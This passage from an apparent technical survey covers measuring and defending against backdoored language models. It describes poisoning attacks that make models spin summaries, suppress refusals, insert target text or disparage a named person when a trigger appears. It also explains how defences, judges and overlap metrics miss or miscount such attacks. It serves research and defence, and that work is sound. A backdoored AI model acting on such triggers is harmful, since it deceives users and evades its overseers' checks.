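With fewer than five labels there are too few margins to fit, so the defender uses a fixed threshold of 0.9. Li and colleagues plot ten clean and ten poisoned models to show that a range of thresholds would work, but a real defender would not have those models. The test for five or more labels also looks for an outlier, and it leaves out only the largest margin when it estimates what is normal. An attacker who targeted every label should therefore be able to defeat it, much as with SODA. Li and colleagues tested only one target per model.

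Within that limit, the token search performed strongly. With Qwen3-4B and seven topics from Yahoo! Answers, it identified the backdoor and its target in 9 or 10 of 10 poisoned models for each of four attacks, with one false alarm among ten clean models. It also recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the "Tell me seriously" triggers, while a search by margin alone recovered 13. With Flan-T5-small on SST-2, the token search found 9 or 10 of 10 in all eight settings, with no false alarms. Its worst result for any model against the two triggers in these experiments, "Tell me seriously" and "mb", was 6 of 10, for a larger Flan-T5 on SST-2.

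The number of classes seems to affect how well PICCOLO works, since it detected only one of the 40 poisoned Yahoo models but between 4 and 9 of 10 on SST-2. The model and the training must matter as well, because Yan and colleagues found PICCOLO close to useless on SST-2 with a different model, RoBERTa.

With two classes and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the token search took 1,400 minutes on one high-end processor, compared with 20 minutes for the gradient version. The time grows in proportion to the number of classes, so seven classes would take more than three days at the same speed.

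An attacker who knows the method can choose a trigger made of praise. The token search still caught "magnificent" in all ten models, but neither version caught "fabulous magnificent" in any. However, other words of praise, such as "outstanding", also set off the "fabulous magnificent" backdoor 42% of the time at the median, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor. ONION, which had missed "Tell me seriously", removed both words of the praise trigger but lowered accuracy by 4%.

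Li and colleagues expect the method to extend to a fixed list of longer answers by multiplying the probabilities of each answer's tokens and leaving the penalty unchanged. They offer no method for models that write arbitrary text, which they call the most challenging version of the problem.

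## Text as the target, and how to count a successful attack

A classifier either gives the attacker's label or it doesn't, so counting successes takes no judgement. A summariser backdoored to praise a politician can do so in many ways, and somebody has to decide which summaries count as praise. The attack success rate (ASR) of a text generator therefore depends on the rule for recognising the target as well as on the model. In a 2026 experiment, two rules gave ASRs of 0% and 85.5% for the same outputs.

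### Four kinds of target

The easiest target to recognise is a fixed sentence, such as a standard refusal that an assistant gives word for word whenever the trigger appears. A tester can search each output for that sentence.

In other attacks the target is a phrase inside an otherwise normal text. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, trained chat models to recommend McDonald's when a question contained the words "fast food". The rest of the answer can vary, so the tester checks only whether the name appears.

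A target can also be a property of the whole text, such as a positive tone, toxicity, or refusal in any wording. No list of words defines these properties, so the tester needs human readers or a model judge (a classifier or language model) to decide whether each output has the property.

The hardest target to recognise is a false statement that can be checked only against the input, such as a wrong figure in a summary of a company's accounts. "The company lost £3 million" is false for one set of accounts and true for another, so the judge must see the accounts, and any image in the input, as well as the summary.

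| Target | Example | How to recognise it | Likely miscount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | A standard refusal | Exact match | Misses paraphrases |
| Phrase in a normal text | A brand name in a recommendation | Search for the phrase | Includes harmless mentions |
| Property of the text | A positive tone about a named person | Human readers or a model judge | Includes texts that would have had the property anyway |
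| False statement about the input | A wrong figure in a summary | Comparison with the source | Includes the model's ordinary factual errors |

A scoring rule made for one kind of target can fail on another. In a second *AutoBackdoor* attack, the target was the claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. Li and colleagues scored both attacks on 50 triggered prompts by searching the answers for the name. In unclear cases, they used a GPT model to judge whether the name appeared in a natural and meaningful context. An answer explaining that McDonald's sells hamburgers and does no AI research would count as a successful attack, even though it contradicts the target claim.

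Searching for the name suits the recommendation attack better, but the error floor is a problem there because a clean model will often mention McDonald's when somebody asks about fast food. With only ten poisoned examples, the *AutoBackdoor* attack succeeded between 31% and 61% of the time on three models, but some of those successes may be recommendations a clean model would also have made.

### Model spinning

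Earlier backdoors in text generators produced a fixed text or replaced particular words. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) introduced model spinning, an attack whose target is a property of the output. A spun summariser writes ordinary summaries unless the article mentions a chosen name, in which case the summary is more positive.

They define the target as a function

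$$t^*_{\text{meta}}:\mathcal{Y}\to\{0,1\}$$

that takes any possible output and returns 1 if the output does what the attacker wants. For a classifier this function just compares two labels. For sentiment it is a second model.

A backdoored classifier must mislabel triggered inputs, because each input has only one correct label. But an article has many acceptable summaries, so a spun model can produce one that is both acceptable and favourable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this undermines defences such as STRIP and Neural Cleanse, which assume that each input has one correct label and that the backdoor changes it.

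The experiments used BART, a text generator from Facebook with 140 million weights, and XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles with very short summaries. During training, a frozen sentiment classifier scored the summariser's output. Training pushed this score up when the trigger was present and down when it was absent, and kept the summaries close to the human-written ones.

To test the result, they summarised each article, replaced a random word in the article with the trigger, and summarised it again. This is a good design because the two versions differ in only one word, so any change in tone must come from that word. The table shows five of their fifteen triggers. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

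| Trigger | Sentiment without trigger | Sentiment with trigger | ROUGE-1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, for comparison | 0.41 | 0.41 | 41.01 |
| Mercedes | 0.41 | 0.70 | 39.30 |
| Twitter | 0.40 | 0.69 | 39.29 |
| Sal Manilla (an invented name) | 0.40 | 0.62 | 40.18 |
| United Nations | 0.40 | 0.50 | 40.94 |
| David Attenborough | 0.40 | 0.49 | 40.95 |

Stronger spin moved the summaries further from the human-written ones. Seven triggers raised sentiment to about 0.7 and lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 to 1.7 points, while another seven raised sentiment only to about 0.5 and lowered ROUGE-1 by at most a quarter of a point.

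These averages don't measure how often the attack succeeded. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 could mean that every summary became somewhat more positive, or that half of them went from 0.4 to 1.0 and the rest did not change. To get a success rate, a tester would have to set a threshold and count the articles whose summary crossed it when the trigger was added.

Another weakness is that the summaries may have been scored by the same classifier used to train the summariser. That classifier had learned sentiment from Yelp and IMDb reviews, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov name no other for the tests. A summariser trained against one classifier may learn to produce whatever that classifier scores highly. One triggered summary differs from the untriggered version mainly in calling an escaped lion "badass", and some others were ungrammatical strings of positive words. A second classifier or a few human readers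 would have shown how much of the rise in sentiment scores reflected a real change in sentiment.

The choice of baseline also matters. On another news set, CNN/DailyMail, the spun model scored 0.52 with the trigger and 0.37 without it, a gap of 0.15. But a clean model scored 0.42, so the triggered summaries were only 0.10 more positive than the clean model's. The other 0.05 came from the untriggered summaries becoming more negative, probably because the training pushed them that way.

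Some of the published examples also show that a summariser can reach the same tone in different ways. In one pair, the ordinary summary reports that floods forced about 1,000 people from their homes, and the triggered one reports that firefighters rescued four farmers. The article mentions the rescue, so the triggered summary is selective but not false. In another pair, Michelin buys a tyre-fitting business for an undisclosed sum without the trigger and for £1.5bn with it, so at least one of the summaries is wrong. A sentiment score doesn't distinguish a selective summary from a false one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) acknowledge in *Spinning Language Models*, a fuller version of the work, that ROUGE doesn't measure truthfulness either.

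The fuller version extends the attack to translation and open-ended text generation. It also adds toxicity and entailment as targets, where entailment means that the text implies a statement the attacker chose. The experiments showed that an attacker could slant a model's output without specifying any of its words. But they are five years old and used small models, so they provide little evidence of how well such attacks work on current models.

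The spin was also fairly easy to remove. Further training on clean data lowered triggered sentiment for "Twitter" to 0.45. That took 50,000 training steps, or 5,000 if the defender first set a random tenth of the model's attention weights to zero. But clean fine-tuning barely weakened the rare-word backdoor in *Hidden Killer*. The difference may come from the targets, since clean summaries directly counteract a shift in tone, while clean reviews never contain the trigger "cf". A defender with a list of suspicious names can also detect spin without access to the model's weights, by inserting each name and looking for selective changes in the output.

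### Counting phrases with Target Match

When the target contains recognisable phrases, a tester can count them. Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023), in *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, proposed a measure called Target Match. For a test set $D$, a set of target phrases $\mathcal{T}$ and a model $M$, it is

$$\text{Target Match}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbb{1}\{t\text{ in }M(x)\}$$

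where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the phrase appears in the output and 0 otherwise. Each output scores the share of the phrases it contains, and Target Match is the average of these scores.

Suppose there are three target phrases, and four triggered summaries contain 3, 3, 1 and 0 of them. Target Match is

$$\frac{1+1+\tfrac13+0}{4}=0.58$$

The attack success rate is 50% if a successful output must contain all three phrases and 75% if one is enough. Target Match avoids this choice but loses some information, since a model that put seven of twelve phrases into every output would also score 0.58.

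Jiang and colleagues attacked T5-small, a small Google text generator, on two summarisation datasets, BillSum (which contains US bills) and XSum. The trigger was a short passage about Mars. The target was a passage about tumour lysis syndrome, a complication of cancer, containing twelve medical phrases. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples and put the trigger at the start of the text, at a random position, or in pieces throughout.

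When the trigger was at the start of the input and all of the model's weights were trained, poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to produce a Target Match of 0.999 on triggered inputs and zero on untriggered ones. The result was the same for both datasets, with about 190 poisoned bills in one and 570 poisoned news articles in the other.

The result doesn't hold for every set-up. On BillSum, at 1% poisoning, a trigger at a random position reached only 0.04 and a trigger split into pieces reached 0.26. Jiang and colleagues also tried prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short run of artificial tokens in front of the input. With prefix-tuning and the trigger at the start, 1% poisoning gave 0.98 on BillSum but almost exactly zero on XSum, although XSum had three times as many poisoned examples. At 5%, the XSum attack worked again, reaching 0.999.

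Jiang and colleagues also computed an attack success rate for the summaries, counting an output as a success if its ROUGE-1 score against the target passage was above 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. The results were nearly identical to Target Match; for the BillSum trigger in pieces, both were 0.2646. The model evidently copied either the whole passage or none of it, so almost any sensible rule would have given the same result.

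### Where overlap scores fail

The two measures give different results when the target appears inside a longer text. Jiang and colleagues also attacked GPT-2 on text completion, where the model may continue the user's text before it produces the target. In one experiment on Wikipedia text, Target Match was 0.98 but the average ROUGE-1 against the target was 0.21.

ROUGE-1 is so low because it also counts the words around the target:

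$$\text{ROUGE-1}=\frac{2\times\text{shared words}}{\text{words in output}+\text{words in target}}$$

If a 40-word target follows 300 words of ordinary text that share no words with it, the score is $80/380=0.21$, even though the output contains the entire target. With an average of 0.21, at most 26% of the outputs could have scored above 0.8. A tester who kept the threshold from the summarisation experiments would have reported that an almost perfect attack failed on at least 74% of outputs.

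Overlap also fails when there are many different targets. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked English-to-German translation and open-ended dialogue. The translation attacks had a single malicious output of four tokens. For dialogue, they wanted varied and fitting insults, so they took offensive replies from film subtitles. The 2,000 triggered test inputs for dialogue had 1,831 different target replies.

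They measured success on both tasks with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 the share of an output's word sequences, up to four words long, that also appear in a reference text. The reference text here was the malicious output. The table gives results for a rare-word trigger.

| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Translation (IWSLT) | Translation (WMT) | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
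| 1 | 90.19 | 97.1 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 99.12 | 99.5 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 100 | 99.9 | 4.13 |

BLEU is low in dialogue even for a model that works normally, because one input has several correct replies with different meanings. A score of 4.13 is far below 100, but it doesn't mean the attack failed. The clean dialogue model scored only 1.86 against real replies, and the backdoored model scored 1.25 on untriggered inputs, less than a third of its score against the insults. BLEU doesn't measure how many of the model's replies were offensive. Sun and colleagues had picked the target replies with a dictionary of hate speech, and counting replies that contain a word from that dictionary would have been a better measure.

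Even the translation scores are not percentages of successful attacks. Suppose an attack works on 90 of 100 inputs, and the other ten produce ordinary 20-token translations that share nothing with the target. BLEU over the whole test set is then about 51, because the long translations contribute far more word sequences than the short target does. If the attack works on 99 inputs, BLEU is about 91. The 90.19 in the table may therefore mean that the attack succeeded almost every time. With a single fixed target, exact matching would have been simpler and easier to interpret.

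### Exact matching and model judges

Exact matching works as long as the model repeats the target word for word. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored "teacher" models to answer every triggered request with one fixed refusal, then used them to train "student" models. Some students learned only from text that the teacher had written. Others learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information than the text. None of the students saw an example of the backdoor during training.

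The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests, and exact matching gave nearly the same result. For the students, exact matching gave 0.0% in every experiment, but a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, found refusals in up to 85.5% of their outputs. The highest rate came from a student model in Google's Gemma family that had learned from the teacher's probabilities. The trigger was a set of common words scattered through the request.

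The students had learned to refuse, but in different words from the fixed refusal sentence. Averaged over all four triggers, the Gemma student gave each token of that sentence a probability of about 56%, which for a sentence of twenty tokens means about one chance in 100,000 of producing it in full. Some students produced replies saying they didn't understand the question, and some cited the trigger as the problem. One reply said that the student couldn't write a database query containing "BadMagic" because that isn't a valid keyword.

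Mansurov and colleagues would have missed their main finding if they had used only exact matching. When the judge scored the responses, students that learned only from the teacher's text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% for untouched models. Students that learned from probabilities refused 20.5%. Exact matching gives zero for all three groups.

A looser search doesn't solve the problem. Mansurov and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and found that this missed some refusals and matched some outputs that weren't refusals.

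Two controls support the 85.5% figure. The same student refused only 4% of requests without the trigger. The untouched Gemma model refused 1.5% of requests with the trigger, so the scattered words don't cause refusals by themselves, even though they make the requests ungrammatical.

However, the judge was instructed to count only explicit refusals, not evasive or deflecting answers. Mansurov and colleagues list "I'm sorry, but I don't understand the question" among the outputs it labelled as refusals, and say such answers were especially common with the scattered-word trigger. That answer contains an apology but no explicit refusal. With a stricter judge, the figure might have been well below 85.5%, though still high enough to show a backdoor.

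Mansurov and colleagues also compared the judge's labels with human labels on 50 randomly chosen examples, and the labels matched on 49 (98%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. The sample may also contain few refusals, since most students rarely refused. If only five examples were refusals and the judge's one error was to miss one of them, it would have missed a fifth of the refusals despite 98% agreement overall.

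A check of this size is enough to support a difference as large as 4% versus 85.5%, but not differences of one or two points between students, because the judge's errors could be larger than that.

### ToxScreen: a judge for each objective

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six open language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The attacks have four objectives, and each objective needs its own rule for counting successes.

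| Objective | What counts as a success | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | The model carries out a harmful request | A classifier built for this purpose, from the HarmBench test suite |
| Safety misclassification | The model labels a harmful message "safe" | None; a search for the word |
| Sentiment steering | The answer is strongly negative | Llama-3-8B, answering yes or no |
| Entity steering | The answer is negative about one person, Elon Musk | Claude Haiku 4.5, choosing between negative, neutral, positive and "not discussed" |

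In the entity attack, the trigger is the subject of the conversation. A gloomy answer about something else is not a success, so Hughes and colleagues use a conditional rate:

$$\text{conditional ASR}=\frac{\#\{\text{outputs negative about the entity}\}}{\#\{\text{outputs that discuss the entity}\}}$$

Suppose that 40 of 100 outputs mention the person and 30 of those are negative. The ordinary success rate is 30%, which is how often users would see a negative answer about the person. Counting only the outputs that mention the person gives the conditional rate, 75%.

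The conditional rate can mislead if a defence changes how often the model mentions the person. If only four of 100 outputs still mention them and three of those are negative, the conditional rate is still 75%, although users now see only three negative answers in 100. The conditional rate can also be zero because the only two outputs that mention the person happened to be neutral. A tester should report the conditional rate, the rate across all outputs, and the number of outputs that mention the person.

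For the strongest entity backdoor in each of the six models, the conditional rate was between 55% and 100% on inputs with the trigger and between 0% and 3% on inputs without it. The second range is not very informative, because inputs without the trigger don't mention the person. The model is unlikely to bring him up, so there is almost nothing to measure. A more useful control would be a clean model answering the same questions about him.

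For the other objectives, accounting for the rate without the trigger considerably changes how the attacks compare. The strongest refusal backdoor in Gemma-3-12B succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 71% for the strongest sentiment backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. But without the trigger, the Gemma model still complied with 45% of harmful requests, while the Llama model was strongly negative only 1% of the time. The trigger therefore added 34 percentage points for Gemma and 70 for Llama.

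### Searching for triggers with a judge

Trigger inversion on a classifier needs a list of labels to search, whereas ToxScreen uses a judge instead of labels. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. This required judging about 3.6 million outputs per model. They considered Claude too expensive for that many and used Llama-3-8B to judge the entity attack as well, so the rates from the search can't be compared directly with the headline rates.

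The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based searches, which build a string step by step to push the model towards the behaviour, never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safety behaviour without using a backdoor.

A trigger's ranking first doesn't always mean much, because random tokens can have the same effect. In the safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also made the model call harmful messages safe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger for refusal suppression ranked first with 97%, but the median random token reached 53%. When random tokens did better than the trigger, the trigger ranked low, as in Qwen3-4B's refusal backdoor, where it came 345th.

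The random tokens provide an error floor for the search, but the defender has to look at their highest success rates as well as the average. Suppose every harmless token has a true success rate of 10%. If the defender tests 24,000 of them on 150 prompts each, the highest measured rate would be a little over 20% by chance. The defender could easily miss a weak trigger among tokens with rates like that.

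Hughes and colleagues therefore added a measure that doesn't depend on outputs. Inside the model, they compute $\sigma_1$, which describes how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and its refusal behaviour. For a candidate $c$, they compare this value with the value for the same input without the candidate:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so $\rho$ should fall, whereas jailbreak strings mostly leave it higher. When the researchers kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a $\rho$ of at most 0.80, most of the false leads disappeared and nearly all the planted triggers remained. But their description of the method gives a $\rho$ threshold of 0.70, so a defender with a new model wouldn't know which to use. A candidate still needs a high success rate from the judge to make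 the list.

The search also needs a rule for what counts as finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to respond to phrases that refer to Joe Biden. In one of these models, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the response up to 97% of the time. A defender who found "Barack Obama" would not have found the planted trigger but would still have good reason to reject the model.

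### What to report with a success rate

Readers can compare two success rates only if they know how each was calculated. They first need to know whether a success requires the exact sentence, all the phrases, one phrase or a score above some threshold, and which outputs are in the denominator.

If a model did the judging, the report should name its version and print the whole prompt, because small differences in wording can change what counts as a success. In ToxScreen, the prompt for sentiment steering requires "over-the-top negative" answers, so a mildly critical one doesn't count. The prompt for entity steering has no such requirement, so that attack has an easier test to pass, although the results show the two attacks side by side.

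The tester should also report the rate without the trigger and, if possible, a clean model's rate with the trigger. All the measurements should use the same judge and, if the trigger is an inserted word or phrase, the same prompts.

Decoding settings, which control how a model turns probabilities into text, can change the result even when the model and the judge stay the same. Mansurov and colleagues stopped each output after 128 tokens, while Jiang and colleagues allowed GPT-2 up to 500. A 128-token limit would cut off a target that appears after 300 words. Random sampling also affects the measured success rate. If a model produces the target 30% of the time, a tester who draws one output per prompt will measure about 30%, but one who draws five and counts a success if any of them contains the target will measure about 83%.

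A model can also learn a target without producing it. With 1% poisoning and all weights trainable, GPT-2's perplexity on test texts with the trigger and target passage added fell from 36.5 to 11.8, meaning the model assigned these texts a much higher probability. Yet Target Match was only 0.001. Perplexity fell almost as far when the passage was added without the trigger, from 33.5 to 13.0, so the model had mostly learned the passage itself rather than its link to the trigger.

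A report that relies on a model judge also needs a human check, with separate results for the outputs the judge accepted and those it rejected. Otherwise, many easy rejections can hide the judge's mistakes about successes. The sample should be large enough to support the differences the report claims. If people agreed with the judge on 490 of 500 examples instead of 49 of 50, the plausible range for the true agreement rate would narrow to 96–99%.

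## Whether the correct output comes back

A defence that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to zero stops the model from producing the attacker's target output, but the model may still get every triggered input wrong. For example, a summariser that returned a blank page for every triggered article would have an ASR of zero. To judge a defence, a tester needs to know whether the target output disappears, how fully the correct output returns on triggered inputs (restoration), and whether the model still handles clean inputs well.

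With two labels, the ASR also measures how often the correct output comes back. If the target is "negative", a triggered positive review comes out either negative (the target) or positive (the correct label), so the share of correct answers is 1 − ASR. This relies on leaving out inputs whose true label is already the target, as is usual and as *BITE* (2022) does. The model must also choose one of the two labels, whereas a language model that writes out its answer might reply that the review is unclear.

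With more labels, there is a third possibility:

$$\text{ASR}+\text{share correct}+\text{share with another wrong label}=1$$

With three or more labels, 1 − ASR is only an upper limit on restoration. Suppose a defended ten-class model gives the target label for 3% of triggered inputs, the correct label for 60% and another wrong label for 37%. The model is wrong on 40% of triggered inputs, even though its ASR of 3% makes the defence look almost perfect.

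*BackdoorBench* (2024), a test suite for image classifiers, calls the share correct "robust accuracy". It reports results for 16 defences against 12 attacks on four datasets. The share of other wrong labels grew with the number of classes, and the researchers concluded that more classes make the correct label harder to recover. However, their clean models were also much less accurate on the two datasets with the most classes. If a model without a backdoor has accuracy $a$ on $K$ labels and spreads its mistakes evenly, it gives a wrong label other than the target for a share

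$$(1-a)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

of the inputs. The table applies this to the clean accuracies of one of the models they tested.

| Dataset | Labels | Clean accuracy | Other wrong labels from ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.65% | 5.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 98.11% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.97% | 28.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57.81% | 42.0% |

Ordinary mistakes alone would put the two largest datasets last. They explain the whole ranking except that defended models made more of these errors on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. That difference is weak evidence that the number of classes has an effect.

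A tester should compare robust accuracy with the model's accuracy on the same inputs without the trigger, not with 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, a robust accuracy of 55% would be almost complete restoration. If the trigger is a rewrite of the whole text, a clean model's accuracy on the rewritten text is a better comparison, because rewriting may have changed the meaning.

*BackdoorBench* also combines restoration and clean accuracy in one score, the robust improvement rate:

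$$\text{RIR}=\frac{1+\text{gain in robust accuracy}-\text{loss of clean accuracy}}{2}$$

where a negative gain or loss counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that raises robust accuracy from 0% to 60% and costs 10 points of clean accuracy scores 0.75, but so does one that raises it to 50% at no cost. The separate figures are more useful, since users who rarely meet a trigger would prefer the defence that costs nothing.

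### Pairing a triggered input with its normal output

A text generator has no list of labels, so the tester needs an example of what the model should have written. In their work on translation and dialogue, Sun and colleagues built a test set of pairs $(x', y)$, where $x'$ is an input with the trigger added and $y$ is the normal output for the same input without the trigger. They scored the defended model's output against $y$ with BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. A high score means the model again produces something close to the normal output.

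On the smaller translation set, a clean model scored 28.78 BLEU against the human translations, so a defence that restored every output would score about the same, not 100. In dialogue, even a clean model's BLEU is close to zero, so the score would barely differ between full restoration and none. A tester could instead use the model's own output on the untriggered input as the reference. If the model generates text without random sampling, a perfectly restored output would match that reference exactly, but the model's ordinary mistakes would count as correct.

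A defence that changes too many inputs can still do well on the paired set. If the trigger is "cf", a defence that deletes the rarest word from every input recovers the original sentence each time, and the model translates it normally. But the paired set contains no clean inputs, so testing on it doesn't show that the same defence deletes names and technical terms from ordinary sentences. Such false alarms can be common. On the smaller translation set, Sun and colleagues found that ONION flagged 47% of clean inputs, compared with 58% of inputs with a syntactic trigger.

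Sun and colleagues therefore propose a combined test on

$$D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{modify}}=\{(x,y)\}\cup\{(x',y)\}$$

where the clean inputs penalise a defence for unnecessary changes. The best defence is the one with the highest score on the whole set.

The combined score depends on the ratio of triggered to clean inputs, and these benchmarks use equal numbers of each. Suppose defence A handles all triggered inputs correctly but only 80% of clean ones, while defence B handles 70% of triggered inputs and 99% of clean ones. On an equal mix, A scores 90% and B scores 84.5%. If only one input in a hundred has a trigger, A scores 80.2% and B scores 98.7%. The combined score helps expose a defence that alters everything, but a company choosing a defence also needs the two separate scores and some idea of how much damage one successful attack would do.

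### ROUGE and a reversed summary

For summaries, the usual measure of similarity is ROUGE. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, write its two common forms as

$$\text{ROUGE-}n=\frac{2\,|b_n(s)\cap b_n(r)|}{|b_n(s)|+|b_n(r)|}\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\,|\text{LCS}(s,r)|}{|s|+|r|}$$

Here $s$ is the summary, $r$ is the reference, and $b_n$ is the collection of all sequences of $n$ neighbouring words, with repeats kept. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. LCS is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

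Suppose the reference is "The council approved the housing plan" and the model writes "The council rejected the housing plan". Each has six words, and they share five, so ROUGE-1 is $10/12=0.83$. The shared words are in the same order, so ROUGE-L is also 0.83. Each sentence has five word pairs and they share three ("the council", "the housing" and "housing plan"), so ROUGE-2 is $6/10=0.60$.

The summary is false, but all three scores are high. "Councillors backed the new homes scheme" is a fair paraphrase of the reference but shares only the word "the" with it, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.17 and its ROUGE-2 is zero. In a longer summary, one changed word lowers the scores even less. Replacing one word in fifty with a word that isn't in the reference lowers a perfect ROUGE-1 to 0.98. A change of tone can lower the scores almost as little, as in the spun summaries of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

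ROUGE is still useful for detecting gross damage. If a defence makes the model write blank, truncated or unrelated summaries, the score falls sharply.

### BERTScore

BERTScore gives credit for paraphrases. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, represent each token by the vector that a language model such as BERT computes for it in its context. They match every token to the most similar token in the other text and average the similarities. For a reference with token vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ and an output with token vectors $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$, all scaled to length 1,

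$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max_j \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_j\max_i \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, when the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference. Matching by meaning is supposed to correct this.

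But "approved" and "rejected" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be similar too, and the other five words of the council sentence still match almost perfectly. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) found that BERTScore isn't sensitive enough when one word in a translation is changed to its opposite. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier tests in which similarity scores stayed high after a sentence was negated. BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. In *FinNuE* (2025), researchers altered figures in financial text by different amounts and checked whether BERTScore ranked the versions correctly. On one set of alterations the rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and a version of BERT trained on financial text did no better.

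BERTScore values also fall in a narrow range, so a small difference can matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest subtracting $b$, the average score of random sentence pairs, and dividing by $1-b$. That makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change which of two outputs scores higher.

### Checking a summary against its source

AlignScore compares the summary with the source document instead of a reference. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes the procedure. AlignScore cuts the source into chunks $c_j$ of about 350 tokens and the summary into $m$ sentences $s_i$. A trained model estimates how well each chunk supports each sentence, $a(c_j,s_i)$, and the score is

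$$\text{AlignScore}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\, a(c_j,s_i)$$

This should catch the council example, because a report of an approval contradicts the claim of a rejection. In a longer summary, a single false sentence lowers the average less. If four sentences score 0.95 and a planted false one scores 0.05, the summary gets 0.77, but five true, loosely worded sentences could also average 0.77. Reporting the lowest sentence score as well would make the planted sentence obvious.

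AlignScore can't detect omissions. A summary that mentions only the favourable half of an article can get full marks, since the article supports every sentence.

The score can also change when a summary's accuracy does not. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, appended empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. This raised the scores of several specialised metrics, including AlignScore, by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected real errors. In one hand-picked case, adding a sentence saying that the summary matched the document raised AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six metrics on seven kinds of edit that preserve meaning and found AlignScore among the least reliable. A defence that makes the model reword its summaries could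 therefore change the score without changing the facts.

The empty phrases in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests had little effect on the scores from GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model. But its scores depended partly on what it had learned in training. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source agreed with common knowledge, and in 3.1% when the source had been altered to contradict it. Such a judge might miss a backdoor that replaces an article's surprising but correct figure with a familiar one.

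### CIDEr and image captions

CIDEr is a score for image captions. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed it to measure how closely a caption agrees with the way most people describe the picture. It reduces words to their stems and gives every sequence of one to four words a weight, which is higher if the sequence is frequent in the caption and lower if people use it for many other images. With $g^n$ the list of weights for sequences of length $n$, and $m$ human captions $s_j$,

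$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

and CIDEr is the average for $n$ from 1 to 4. "Eagle" counts for much more than "a" or "sitting", so a caption that names the wrong animal loses more than it would under ROUGE.

An attacker can still add words to a caption without lowering its score much. Suppose the model's caption and a human one have the same four content words, and the attacker adds a fifth. If all five words have equal weight, the single-word score falls from 1 to $\sqrt{4/5}=0.89$, even if the added word names an object that isn't in the picture. CIDEr doesn't use the image, so it can't distinguish a false detail from a true one that no annotator mentioned. Using more human captions reduces this problem, and Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 per image because they found the usual five too few.

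CIDEr-D, a later version of CIDEr, limits the credit for repeated words and penalises captions whose length differs from the reference. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) explains that these changes make it harder for a poor caption to get a high score. They don't penalise a caption of normal length for containing one false word.

### High scores for texts that are not summaries

Mu and Lim tested how badly a text could read and still score well. They trained a small model to predict which words of a news article would appear in the human-written summary, then strung the predicted words together in fragments copied from the article. A typical result ends "three in the. the Ashes and he s."

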